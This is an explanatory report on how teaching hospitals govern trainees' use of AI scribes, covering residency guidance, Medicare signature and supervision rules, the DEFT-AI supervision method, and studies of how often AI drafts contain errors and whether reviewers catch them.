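In early 2026, hospitals writing these policies had little national guidance to draw on. Giordano and Jones (2026), in *AI Scribe Use in Residency Training*, searched the websites of five US organizations and emailed them: the ACGME, the AMA, the AAMC, the American Board of Medical Specialties and the American Academy of Dermatology. None had guidelines for residents on AI scribes. The AMA called for AI to be safe, accurate and non-discriminatory, and the AAMC had general principles for AI in medical education, but neither addressed residents' notes.

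The two researchers also searched PubMed, an index of medical research, and found only two studies of AI-assisted documentation in residency. These suggested that AI reduced the burden and mental effort of documentation, and that the notes were about as good as those residents wrote. The findings are encouraging, but two studies are little basis for a national rule.

Giordano and Jones call for guidelines on five topics: what residents may use an AI scribe for, how they review its drafts, how notes are signed off, who is accountable and how patients consent. Their list does not specifically include when in training a resident may start using a scribe, which Queen's and Western settle first. Becker's Hospital Review quotes the researchers as calling the lack of guidance for residents "a critical gap".

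The search was fairly narrow. Dermatology was the only specialty with its own society on the list, and the list had no Canadian organizations. The review also looked for guidance from national bodies, so it would have missed local rules such as UnityPoint's. It shows that the main US organizations had not addressed the question, but many residents may still have had rules to follow.

In late 2025 the AMA adopted a policy to expand AI training throughout medical education, according to the AMA's *Resident physicians are using health AI tools. Now what?* Such training may prepare residents to use an AI scribe, but programs still have to decide when to let them.

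### What ACGME proposes to require

ACGME (2026) accepted comments on the proposed revision of its common requirements until October 23. The revision would take effect in July 2028 if the ACGME board adopts it.

The proposal mentions AI in two requirements. Requirement 4.3 would require programs to teach and assess professionalism and ethical conduct, "including in the use of technology (e.g., artificial intelligence)". Requirement 4.9 covers systems-based practice, or working effectively within the wider health system. It would require programs to teach and assess residents' ability to use the system's resources for patients, including "existing and emerging technologies (e.g., artificial intelligence)".

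In both places, the revision also shifts the duty toward the program. The existing wording requires residents to demonstrate professionalism and an awareness of the health system, while the new wording would require the program to provide instruction and assessment. A program that only told its residents to use AI responsibly would probably not meet the new requirement.

Still, ACGME mentions AI only as an example, and the guidance accompanying these two requirements adds nothing about it. Programs might offer anything from a privacy lecture and a short quiz to months of training in finding errors in AI drafts. Neither requirement settles whether a first-year resident may use an AI scribe. The guidance lists record-keeping as a communication skill but doesn't address whether a resident can demonstrate that skill with a note drafted by software.

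The proposed requirements on levels of supervision do not mention AI either. They would require each program to have a written supervision policy that covers "all patient care activities" and explains how the program judges whether a resident is ready for more independence. A program could also use this policy to state when a resident may use an AI scribe and who must read the resulting note.

ACGME's guidance on supervision includes examples that a program could adapt for AI. A resident might have to complete a certain number of simulations before performing a procedure, or a certain number of successful supervised procedures before working under indirect supervision. For AI scribes, a program could ask for 20 unaided notes that an attending has judged sound, or have the resident correct a set of faulty AI drafts. ACGME does not suggest either of these, but they would fit its approach.

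The revision was still a proposal in early December 2026. UA.News' *US proposes dropping requirement to train residents to detect substance use disorders*, which relays a report by the health news outlet STAT, describes plans to shorten the requirements by 43%. The article covers the removal of training in pain management and substance use disorders, and does not mention AI. According to the article, ACGME updates these requirements once a decade. If that pace continues, the new wording on AI might have to last until the late 2030s, although the tools have changed a great deal in the past three years.

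The wording could still change before then. CORD, the organization of emergency medicine residency directors, is collecting its members' views for a formal comment (*ACGME New Program Requirements Released*, 2026). Fellowships have their own common requirements, which ACGME is revising separately. ACGME surveyed people involved in fellowship training until August 7 and plans to give an update at its 2027 conference (AAIM, *ACGME Opens Fellowship CPR Stakeholder Survey*, 2026). A hospital may therefore have to follow different timetables for its residents and its fellows.

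### Time, milestones or a supervisor's judgment

With no national rule on when residents may start using AI, programs have to choose what permission should depend on. Time in training is the simplest basis, because everyone knows the date and it is the same at every site. At Queen's, first-year residents may not use AI scribes, so they don't have to decide whether to ask for one, and a preceptor who is running late cannot offer one to save time. The rule also guarantees residents a year of practice in writing notes unaided.

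The drawback of a schedule is that residents learn at different speeds. In its proposed guidance on supervision, ACGME acknowledges that skills vary considerably even among residents at the same level. A first-year resident who already writes excellent notes has to wait for the scribe, while a weaker second-year resident gets it unless the program has noticed the problem and started remediation. Residents who wait also miss the scribe's benefits, which are greater for trainees than for other clinicians, according to early evidence cited in *From authoring to editing*, a paper on teaching trainees to review AI notes.

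Milestones handle differences between residents better because permission depends on what each one can do. *Integrating AI Scribes into Medical Education* (2026), a pilot study in a residency program, similarly recommends that residents master basic documentation before they use AI. It also recommends requiring a person to edit every draft. But assessing each resident takes faculty time. If the program waits for its competency committee, which may meet only twice a year, a resident who is ready in August could still be waiting in December.

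Assessing how well residents write notes may also measure the wrong skill, because a resident who writes good notes can still overlook an omission in a well-written AI draft. *From authoring to editing* argues that trainees are moving from writing notes to editing them without any defined competency for editing, and recommends teaching it through simulation. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* likewise reports finding no curriculum on reviewing scribe output, apart from vendors' lessons on using their software. WMed's competency expectations come closer, but a resident who knows that a scribe can leave things out may still not notice when it does.

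Milestones can also become harder to assess once residents use AI, because the program can learn little from a polished note about how well the resident writes without help. To find out whether the skill has lasted, the program would need to ask for an unaided note occasionally. The Queen's schedule does not require this after the first year.

Unlike a rule based on time in training or a past milestone, a supervisor can take account of the circumstances of each visit. If the supervisor knows that today's patient has a complicated history, or that the resident missed two errors in yesterday's drafts, the supervisor can refuse the scribe for that visit.

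However, the decision then depends on the supervisor, and one may allow scribes for everything while another distrusts them altogether. Queen's Family Medicine acknowledges that its preceptors' use of scribes varies between sites, so some may be judging a tool they have never used. A supervisor who has worked with a resident for only a few days also has little basis for judging how well that resident writes. Because supervisors assess residents, a resident who would rather practice writing may find it awkward to turn down a scribe that the supervisor prefers.

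The two studies that Giordano and Jones found dealt with workload and note quality, so they offer little help in choosing between these approaches. Combining the approaches makes sense because each covers something the others miss. Western comes closest to this, with a minimum year, benchmarks and the supervisor's approval. This adds administrative work, and a resident may have to wait because one person has not yet agreed. Western's conditions also don't include the ability to find errors in an AI draft, so a resident could meet all of them and still miss an omission, leaving the supervisor who reviews the note to catch it.

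## What does a supervisor's signature on a trainee's note require?

In the US, much of what a supervising physician must do before signing a trainee's note comes from the rules of Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Medicare helps teaching hospitals pay for residents' salaries and training. It pays a separate doctor's fee for a visit only if a fully qualified physician took part in the care or, in some clinics, closely reviewed it, and the signed note is the evidence of this. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, wrote these rules for notes that trainees write themselves, but with an AI scribe, the supervising physician may be verifying text that no person wrote.

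### When a resident writes the note

The federal regulation *Services Furnished by Physicians in Providers, Supervising Physicians in Teaching Settings* requires the attending to provide the service personally or be present for its key portion while the resident provides it. In an ordinary visit, the key portion is the part that determines how much the doctor can charge. In surgery, it is every critical part of the operation, but not the opening and closing.

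The attending usually has to be in the room to count as present. At training sites outside metropolitan areas, the attending may join by live video. CMS has also permanently allowed live video at all sites when the resident is seeing the patient by telehealth, according to AAMC's *Medicare Virtual Resident Supervision* (2025).

The record must show that the attending was present and took part in managing the patient. A resident or nurse may document this, as CMS clarified in *Documentation of Evaluation and Management Services of Teaching Physicians* (2019), a change to its billing manual. The attending must still sign and date the note, according to CMS's *Guidelines for Teaching Physicians, Interns & Residents* (2024). The resident's and attending's entries then count together as the record of the visit.

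Attendings often add a short attestation, such as "I examined the patient with the resident and agree with the plan." A false attestation can lead to legal penalties. Many doctors insert the sentence with a macro, a command that produces stock text. CMS allows this if the doctor adds it personally in a secure system and the note also describes what was specific to that patient on that date. Palmetto GBA, a company that handles Medicare claims, warns in *Teaching Physicians* that the documentation is insufficient if the resident and the attending both use only macros.

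This requirement helps expose notes made of stock phrases. It is much less useful for detecting an AI draft that neither doctor has read, because the draft is still full of details about the patient.

In some primary care clinics, residents may handle simpler visits without the attending in the room. Under the federal regulation, the resident must have completed more than six months of training. The attending may direct no more than four residents at a time and can have no other duties while doing so. During or immediately after each visit, the attending must review the history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatments with the resident. The record must show how much the attending participated.

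If the hospital and program allow it, a resident in the seventh month of training could therefore see a patient alone with an AI scribe running. The attending could sign the note without having seen the patient that day.

### When a student writes the note

Before 2018, an attending could rely on only two parts of a student's note: the review of systems (questions about symptoms in each part of the body) and the past, family and social history. The attending had to rewrite the rest. On February 2, 2018, CMS changed its manual to let attendings verify all of a student's documentation instead of rewriting it, according to the AAMC. The change applied to visits from January 1 of that year.

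When a student writes the note, the attending doesn't have to retype it. But under the CMS manual, the attending must personally perform or repeat the physical examination and the medical decision-making (working out what is wrong and what to do about it). Watching the student do these things is not enough, although the attending can be present while a resident does them.

Under CMS rules, the attending must verify the history a student recorded but, unlike the examination, doesn't have to repeat it. This is a weak point when software writes the draft, because if the draft leaves out a medicine the patient mentioned, repeating the examination won't reveal the omission.

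The manual text does not explain how to verify a note. CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024) tells doctors to "review and verify (sign and date)" a student's entry, so a later reader can see only a signature and a date as evidence of the review.

A resident cannot do this verification for the attending. CMS lets a student contribute to a billable visit with only a resident physically present, but the manual separately requires the teaching physician, Medicare's term for the attending, to verify all student documentation and findings. This applies even if the resident has watched the student, corrected the note and signed their own entry.

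### What the signature and date confirm

CMS defines a handwritten signature as a mark signifying "knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation." Because the definition uses "or", a doctor can approve a note without knowing first-hand that every sentence is true. Under 2012 guidance on human scribes from CGS Medicare, another claims contractor, the doctor's signature affirms that the note adequately documents the care provided, whoever typed it.

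Signatures must be legible and include the signer's credentials and the date, according to CGS Medicare's *CERT Signature Errors on the Rise* (2025), which reports a growing number of denials for missing, illegible or undated signatures. A doctor who forgets to sign a note cannot add a late signature. CMS instead accepts a separate statement from the note's author, except for orders. CMS calls this statement an attestation too, but it confirms who made the entry, whereas the attending's usual attestation describes their part in the visit.

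Later corrections must show who made them and when, according to CGS Medicare (2025). This helps when the attending finds an error after signing, but it does not help a reader tell which sentences in a newly signed note came from the student and which from the software.

### What CMS has said about AI drafts

In July 2025, CMS revised its fact sheet on signatures to cover AI, according to LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements*. A physician or other qualified practitioner must sign records that someone else has transcribed, and CMS now applies this rule to records transcribed by AI or dictation software.

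This makes clear that an AI-written record needs a signature, but "transcribed" doesn't quite describe what an AI scribe does. Unlike a typist, the scribe condenses what is said, so the doctor has to check for missing details as well as spelling errors.

In July 2026 CMS proposed giving clinicians credit for overseeing AI tools, in a program that adjusts Medicare payments according to performance. HCC Buddy's *CMS proposes a MIPS activity for AI governance* (2026) reports that one of the proposal's examples was "AI-generated notes with clinician review." The description asks for policies on evaluating and monitoring AI but does not specify what a reviewer should check.

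Neither statement deals with trainees or settles whether an AI draft counts as "student documentation" once a student has edited it. If it does, the attending may verify it under the 2018 rule, but otherwise the attending is relying on a rule that wasn't written for such drafts. A cautious attending would have the student confirm every statement in the draft and would personally check the ones that affect treatment.

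### One visit, from recording to signature

Suppose a 74-year-old woman comes to a hospital clinic with shortness of breath and swollen ankles. All the necessary permissions for an AI scribe are in place. A fourth-year student starts the scribe and asks about her past health. The resident is not in the room yet, which Medicare allows for this part of the history. The patient says she takes ibuprofen most days for her bad knees.

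The resident then joins them for the rest of the history. The scribe's draft leaves out the ibuprofen and includes a finding of clear lungs, although nobody has listened to the patient's lungs.

The student deletes the sentence about the lungs but does not notice that the ibuprofen is missing. The resident examines the patient, adds the findings and writes that heart failure is likely. The attending hears the resident's summary, repeats the examination, agrees, and decides on a diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed fluid. The attending then reads and signs the note.

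| Step | What someone knows first-hand | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The student heard the whole history; the resident heard the second part | That the microphone picked up what the patient said |
| AI draft | Nothing, because no person has checked it | Everything in it |
| Student's edits | The conversation, as far as the student remembers it | Anything the student has forgotten |
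| Resident's edits | The resident's own examination and reasoning, and the second part of the history | The past history, and the student's check of the draft |
| Attending's signature | The attending's own examination and decisions, and whatever the patient repeats | Most of the history, and both trainees' checks |

The false statement about the lungs was unlikely to stay in the note, because the resident and the attending both listened to the patient's chest. Only the student could notice from memory that the note left out the ibuprofen. Ibuprofen can cause fluid retention, so it may be contributing to the swelling, and taking it with a diuretic can harm the kidneys.

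The resident relied on the student for the past history, and the attending relied on both, even though the note looks as if all three checked it. The attending could have found the omission by asking the patient what she takes for pain.

The student could also have forgotten the ibuprofen if they had written the note unaided, but they would have had to go back over the conversation to write the history. With a finished paragraph on the screen, it is easy to check only what it contains and miss what it leaves out.

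### What the attending needs for a real review

The attending first needs to know that software wrote the draft. Medicare does not guarantee this, because CMS does not require doctors to document who transcribed an entry. Disclosure therefore depends on local rules, such as Calgary's requirement that the note record the use of an AI scribe. An attending who knows a scribe was used can check for its typical errors, such as an omitted medicine or a recorded examination that never took place.

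By seeing the patient, the attending gets information that has not passed through the software or the trainee. The attending doesn't have to repeat the whole interview. In the clinic visit above, a few questions about the main symptom, medicines and allergies would have covered the facts most likely to change the treatment.

The attending also needs to hear how the trainee reached the assessment. *From authoring to editing* points out that a note can be factually correct and still misrepresent the visit, by giving a minor finding too much weight or by ordering the findings in a way that implies different reasoning. An attending can't detect this from the note alone. Asking the trainee before opening the note is better, because a trainee with the draft in front of them can read its reasoning aloud.

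With access to the AI draft, the attending could see what the trainee changed. If the draft and the final note are identical, the draft may have been good or the trainee may not have read it, so the attending should ask. The transcript is more useful for finding omissions. In the example, searching it for "knees" would have led to the ibuprofen, if the speech recognition had picked it up.

Reading a full transcript for every patient would take too long. *Generative AI in psychiatric education* suggests a more realistic approach to learners' use of AI in general, in which supervisors periodically review learners' AI logs and programs audit use across whole groups. An attending could do the same with scribes by comparing a few of each resident's notes with their transcripts. The hospital would have to keep the transcripts long enough for this, and so would store more patient information.

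All of this takes time, and the person who saves time with a scribe may not be the one who has to review the note. *From authoring to editing* cites a study of 8,581 clinicians at five academic centers, in which those who adopted scribes saved an average of 13 minutes in the EHR per eight hours of scheduled time. Residents saved 94 minutes. If a clinic uses that time to book more patients, the attending will have more notes to review in the same afternoon.

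Medicare's primary care exception at least limits how many residents an attending supervises and bars the attending from other duties. A similar limit would make sense wherever residents use scribes. Human review protects patients only if the reviewer can find errors and looks for them, and *From authoring to editing* argues that published studies have not established either condition.

### Questioning a trainee with DEFT-AI

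Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin proposed DEFT-AI, a method for supervisors whose trainees use AI in clinical reasoning, in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2025). DEFT-AI stands for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation on the trainee's future use of AI.

The method is meant for cases where an AI answer influences a trainee who cannot fully retrace how the software reached it. The blog *Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care* (2026), which summarizes the article, describes accepting such an answer as a "leap of faith." The supervisor may know less about the software than the trainee does. *Foundations of AI in Clinical Education*, a set of training slides for teachers (Chang and Day, 2025), describes a supervisor who sees a trainee using a phone just before the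 trainee presents a patient, and who worries that the AI "knows" more than the supervisor does. The slides advise supervisors to admit that they are not experts and learn alongside the trainee.

Suppose the resident in the clinic visit had also asked an approved question-answering tool what causes swollen ankles and breathlessness, and the tool had listed heart failure first. The attending could use DEFT-AI as follows.

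1. **Diagnosis.** The attending asks for the resident's own list of possible causes before hearing what the tool suggested. Then the attending asks what the resident typed and whether the answer changed their mind. The resident says that they had thought of kidney disease, but dropped it after reading the answer.

2. **Evidence.** The attending asks which findings support heart failure and which count against it. The attending also asks how the tool might have reached its answer and where it tends to be weak. The resident realizes that the question they typed did not mention any medicines, and that they never asked the patient about painkillers.

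3. **Feedback.** The resident reflects on what went wrong, with the attending's help. The problem here was that the resident stopped looking for causes once the tool had named a plausible one.

4. **Teaching.** The attending explains which drugs cause fluid retention. They could also rewrite the question together, include the patient's medicines without identifying her, and compare the new answer with a clinical guideline.

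5. **Recommendation.** The attending decides how the resident should use the tool from now on. The resident might use it only after writing down their own diagnoses, and go through the answers with the attending for the next few patients.

For this last step, Chang and Day suggest deciding whether the trainee's use of AI needs direct or indirect supervision. They also tell supervisors to consider whether they need more training themselves.

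Abdulnour and colleagues distinguish two ways of working with AI that the supervisor can discuss at this point. A "centaur" gives the AI a defined task but decides the diagnosis and treatment plan themselves. A "cyborg" works with the AI at every step, prompting and correcting it. According to the blog's summary, the centaur approach is preferable for high-risk tasks because constant collaboration makes it easier to lose a skill.

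The method has started to appear in teaching guidance. The American Academy of Allergy, Asthma & Immunology (AAAAI, 2026) recommends it for supervising fellows. In British Columbia, a student summary from the UBC Faculty of Medicine (2026) tells students to use a DEFT-AI check during clinical reasoning and to keep "cyborg mode" for low-risk tasks such as drafting emails. The January guideline had left AI scribes under review, but the March summary bars students from using them independently in the first three years and requires explicit approval and the patient's consent in the fourth.

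DEFT-AI needs some adapting for scribes, because a trainee may regard the AI draft as paperwork rather than advice. The attending could ask the trainee what the patient said that is missing from the draft, what they corrected, and which statement they are least sure of. Going through all the steps for every note would be impractical in a busy clinic, but an attending could choose one or two patients per session, preferably including one whose note seemed to need no changes.

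*From authoring to editing* recommends using the DEFT-AI steps to discuss simulated visits in which the teacher has planted errors in the draft. The teacher therefore knows what the trainee should have found. In a real clinic, the attending doesn't know in advance which errors the draft contains, and a resident can explain heart failure very well without knowing about the ibuprofen. To check whether the resident has missed something like this, the attending has to go back to the patient or the transcript.

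## How often are AI drafts wrong, and do reviewers catch the errors?

In the main studies that counted faulty notes, between about a third and 70% of AI drafts contained at least one error. Most of the errors that doctors rated for harm were minor, but at one hospital about one draft in 20 contained an error that could have seriously harmed the patient if left uncorrected. Hospitals rely on the people who edit and sign the notes to find these errors. Most evidence on how well they do this comes from studies of fully trained doctors, and in the most direct test those doctors missed two-thirds of the errors.

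### Errors in drafts of real visits

The University of California, Davis, tried out an AI scribe in its clinics in July and August 2024. The 31 physicians who volunteered produced 7,545 notes with it. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked each physician to rate 20 of their own drafts. Most rated fewer, so the results cover 356 drafts.

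The physicians reported omissions in 64 drafts (18%) and hallucinations in 41 (11.5%). In 33 drafts (9.3%), the scribe got something discussed in the visit wrong or attributed it to the wrong person, such as listing a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. The physicians had concerns about bias in four drafts. About two-thirds of the drafts received a perfect score.

For each error, the physician also rated the potential for harm if it stayed in the note, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent). Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes, and a third left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. Omissions were more common than hallucinations but less often serious. Seven of the 64 omissions were rated 4 or 5, compared with 9 of the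 41 hallucinations.

The scribe's vendor could supply editing data for 960 of the notes. Physicians left 143 of these (14.9%) unchanged, and in the median note they changed 9% of the words. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across individual physicians. Specialty may explain part of this range, since the median was 34% in otolaryngology and 8% in family practice. In another US medical group, clinicians reported that 21.1% of 494 notes needed no editing, according to *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*.

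Many drafts need no correction, so an unedited note may be accurate and may have been read. But a physician who almost never changes anything may have stopped checking the drafts. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking editing rates after a hospital introduces an AI scribe.

The UC Davis physicians rated their drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit. If a physician forgot that a patient had mentioned a supplement, its absence from the draft did not count as an omission. The physicians were also early adopters who had volunteered for the pilot, so other doctors might notice more or fewer errors.

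### Tests with scripts and recordings

In a simulation, researchers can check the draft against a script or a recording. For *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro (2025) turned 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher read the patient's lines and a resident read the doctor's, and one of two commercial AI scribes produced a draft from the conversation. The residents then looked for errors in the drafts.

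Of 44 AI drafts, 31 (70%) had at least one error, and there were 127 errors in total. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. One draft, for example, did not record which ear an examination finding referred to.

A larger test found a lower rate. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations, producing 565 notes. Some consultations were recordings and others were scenarios the researchers wrote. One AI model searched the notes for possible errors. Two models then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. The errors that remained after this check affected 177 notes, or 31.3%.

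The scribes in this test had no access to a patient record, and they often invented a name, a sex or a date that a hospital system might have supplied. Excluding those errors, the rate was 24.8%. The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. In one chest pain consultation, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible but the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations.

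In samples of these results, a physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 errors and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. But they also upheld all 13 errors in their samples that the AI models had rejected. The true rate may therefore be higher than 31.3%, or the clinicians may have tended to agree with whatever they were asked to check. Fox lists a Composo address, and the team runs its own AI judge in production.

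### Are notes written by people better?

Researchers from the Veterans Health Administration gave audio recordings of five standardized primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, and compared their notes, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters who didn't know which notes were AI-written scored them for qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organization.

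The human notes scored higher for every visit. The largest gap was for a patient with back pain, whose visit was recorded with background noise. Clinicians averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI scribes 20.3, epocrates reports. For a patient with chest pain, the scores were 42.2 and 34.8. Two of the visits included accented speech, and in one the patient and clinician wore masks, according to NEJM Clinician. Noise, accents and masks made some recordings difficult, but they are common in real clinics.

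A smaller outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, had the opposite result. Reviewers compared 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments, and the AI notes averaged 37.06 points out of 40 against 34.6 for the clinicians' notes. The AI notes did better mainly because they were more thorough and better organized. Their accuracy score was slightly lower, at 4.67 out of 5 against 4.83, so notes can score higher overall and still be less accurate.

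Trainees who write notes without AI will make mistakes too, as physicians do. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits, according to Fox and colleagues. Although the study was a scribe vendor's evaluation of its own product, it still shows that notes written by people need checking for errors.

### Why the rates differ

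| Study | Material | Who judged it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 drafts of real visits | The physician who saw the patient | Omissions in 18% of drafts, hallucinations in 11.5% |
| Biro | 44 drafts of scripted visits | Residents who had read the doctor's lines | At least one error in 70% of drafts |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes on recorded or scripted consultations | AI models, with clinicians checking samples | At least one confirmed error in 31.3% of notes |
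| UW Medicine | Notes on five simulated visits | 30 raters who did not know the author | Lower quality scores for AI notes on every visit |

Part of the difference comes from what researchers count. *For the record*, a research review by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), cites a study in which doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. That rate is per sentence, while the 11.5% at UC Davis is per draft. If each sentence in a 20-sentence note independently had a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the note would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9853²⁰).

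The share of errors that are omissions is also easy to confuse with the share of notes that contain one. Omissions made up 83% of the errors from one of Biro's products, but this does not mean that 83% of its notes had an omission. Fox and colleagues classed only 23.1% of their confirmed errors as omissions, but they found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at UC Davis.

Measured error rates also depend on the setting. When a visit is scripted, researchers can notice every missing detail, including some that a doctor would reasonably leave out. But actors reading in turn are easier to transcribe than a family talking at once. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 38% of scribe users reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room, and 35% reported more with complex medical histories. O'Kane and colleagues also report differences between products, with only 35.8%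 of statements consistent when several scribes documented the same visit.

The standard for judging errors may affect the measured error rate most. Fox and colleagues took about a fifth of their notes and had the same AI model review the same suspected errors under two sets of instructions. The model confirmed 9.3% of them when it had to reject any it could defensibly reject, and 79.0% under more lenient instructions. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error.

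When a vendor quotes an error rate, a hospital should therefore ask who counted the errors and by what rule. The UC Davis figures are the most relevant to daily practice because the patients were real and the physicians rated harm, but they probably undercount omissions, for the reason given above.

### Why omissions are harder to spot

Omissions are the most common type of error in most of these studies, and also in other AI-written medical documents. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing* lists one study with 6 omissions and 1 invented statement in 50 notes, and another with 25 omissions and 2 hallucinations in 100 summaries.

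Biro suggests that reviewers might miss omissions because they have to recall the missing information, whereas they can recognize a false statement on the screen. Recall gets harder after seeing several more patients. For example, a resident who reads "no known allergies" may remember the patient mentioning penicillin, but if the draft has no allergy section, nothing prompts that memory.

AI checkers have a similar weakness with omissions. A companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), used pairs of notes that were identical except for one error and tested whether AI judges, given the transcript, scored the faulty note lower. Guessing would give 50%. Results for eight versions of the judge ranged from 79% to 94% when the error was an added or altered statement, but only from 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

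The software judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. But the more sensitive of the two methods that did this flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. Hospitals can't yet rely on this kind of software alone to find omissions. The same approach makes sense for trainees, who could jot down the patient's main complaint, medicines, allergies and plan before opening the draft, and then check that each is there.

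Hallucinations can be more dangerous than omissions. In the sentence-by-sentence study that O'Kane and colleagues cite, 44% of hallucinated sentences could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of omissions. The UC Davis ratings show a similar pattern. A reviewer who checks only for omissions could miss a rarer but more harmful hallucination.

### What clinicians say they check

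The most recent survey of checking habits, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026), covered 126 physicians, residents, nurses and public health specialists at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2026. Fifty-six of them used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week. They mostly used ChatGPT, and mostly for referral letters and discharge documents.

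On average, these regular users said they checked 70.3% of the AI's outputs line by line before putting them in the record. Nearly two-thirds (64.3%) had come across an error that could have affected a patient's care. Those who had seen such an error said they checked 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% among those who had not. People who trusted the AI more tended to check less, although the survey can't show which came first.

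Checking 70% of outputs may be less careless than it sounds, because a doctor might reasonably skim a routine translation and read a discharge summary closely. However, the figures are self-reported estimates, and few doctors would want to admit that they don't read what they sign. Unlike users of a scribe, ChatGPT users supply the facts themselves, so they have something to compare the text with.

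The survey also found that 29 of the 36 residents were regular users of AI, compared with 12 of the 34 attendings. A resident at this hospital could easily be using AI under a supervisor who has little experience of its errors.

British general practitioners also vary in how much they correct. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of scribe users found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About 41% corrected nearly all notes, while 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. Roughly half considered the errors insignificant or minor.

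### What clinicians change

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 notes. The researchers found 713 edited passages in the notes, which came from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties at the University of California, Irvine.

Most of the edits concerned medical content. Orders, procedures and tests came up in 40.0% of the edited passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medicines in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. A passage could fall into several categories. In one draft, the dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra was "one pump" twice a day, which the clinician changed to 500 mg. Changes of tone or certainty were much less common.

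So when clinicians edit, they often correct things that matter to the patient. But some edits only make a correct statement more precise, as when a clinician changed "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy," so the number of edits is not the number of errors. The researchers also sampled only notes that clinicians had edited and did not compare them with recordings of the visits, so their results can't show how many errors the clinicians missed.

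### Errors planted in messages to patients

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether reviewers catch known errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the experiment, in which 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 replies in a simulation and could edit them before "sending" them.

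Four of the replies contained errors. One had a typo in a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty AI drafts. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician corrected them all. Yet 90% said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use.

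Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty replies without any edits. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited the reply and still left the error in. Editing rates may therefore be an unreliable measure of how carefully doctors review drafts. A trainee may reword an AI draft without noticing that it gives the wrong dose.

Most of the replies were sound, and the researchers suggest that this may have made the physicians less vigilant. If so, serious errors in scribe drafts could be even harder to catch, because they are rarer. About one draft in 20 at UC Davis contained a serious error, compared with more than one reply in five in the experiment.

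Fox and colleagues note that the physicians in the experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. This does not support the idea that omissions are especially hard to catch. But the physicians could compare the reply with the patient's message, which contained the warning signs the AI had ignored. After a clinic visit, a doctor has no such written record to compare with the draft unless they open the transcript. Biro's point about memory may therefore still hold for scribes, but it needs a direct test.

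The two-thirds figure is a rough guide because the study was small, used only four errors and involved no real patients. Reviewers have done much better with speech-recognition notes. In research cited by O'Kane and colleagues, human review reduced clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition tends to produce wrong or garbled words, which are easier to spot than a well-written sentence about something that never happened.

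### Automation bias and experience

Automation bias was a concern before AI scribes existed. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions presented as an AI system's. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves and made some of them wrong.

The wrong suggestions misled all the groups, but they misled the least experienced readers most. Those readers' accuracy fell from about 80% with correct suggestions to about 20% with wrong ones, while very experienced readers' accuracy fell from about 82% to 45%. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) treats this kind of evidence as a signal that needs further testing, because it comes from a single simulated experiment.

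Checking a note is very different from rating a mammogram, because a doctor reviewing a draft has to remember the visit, while the radiologists had the complete image in front of them. The experiment is still relevant to trainees because it suggests that knowledge gives some protection against a confident wrong answer. A first-year resident may not recognize an implausible dose that an attending might notice at once.

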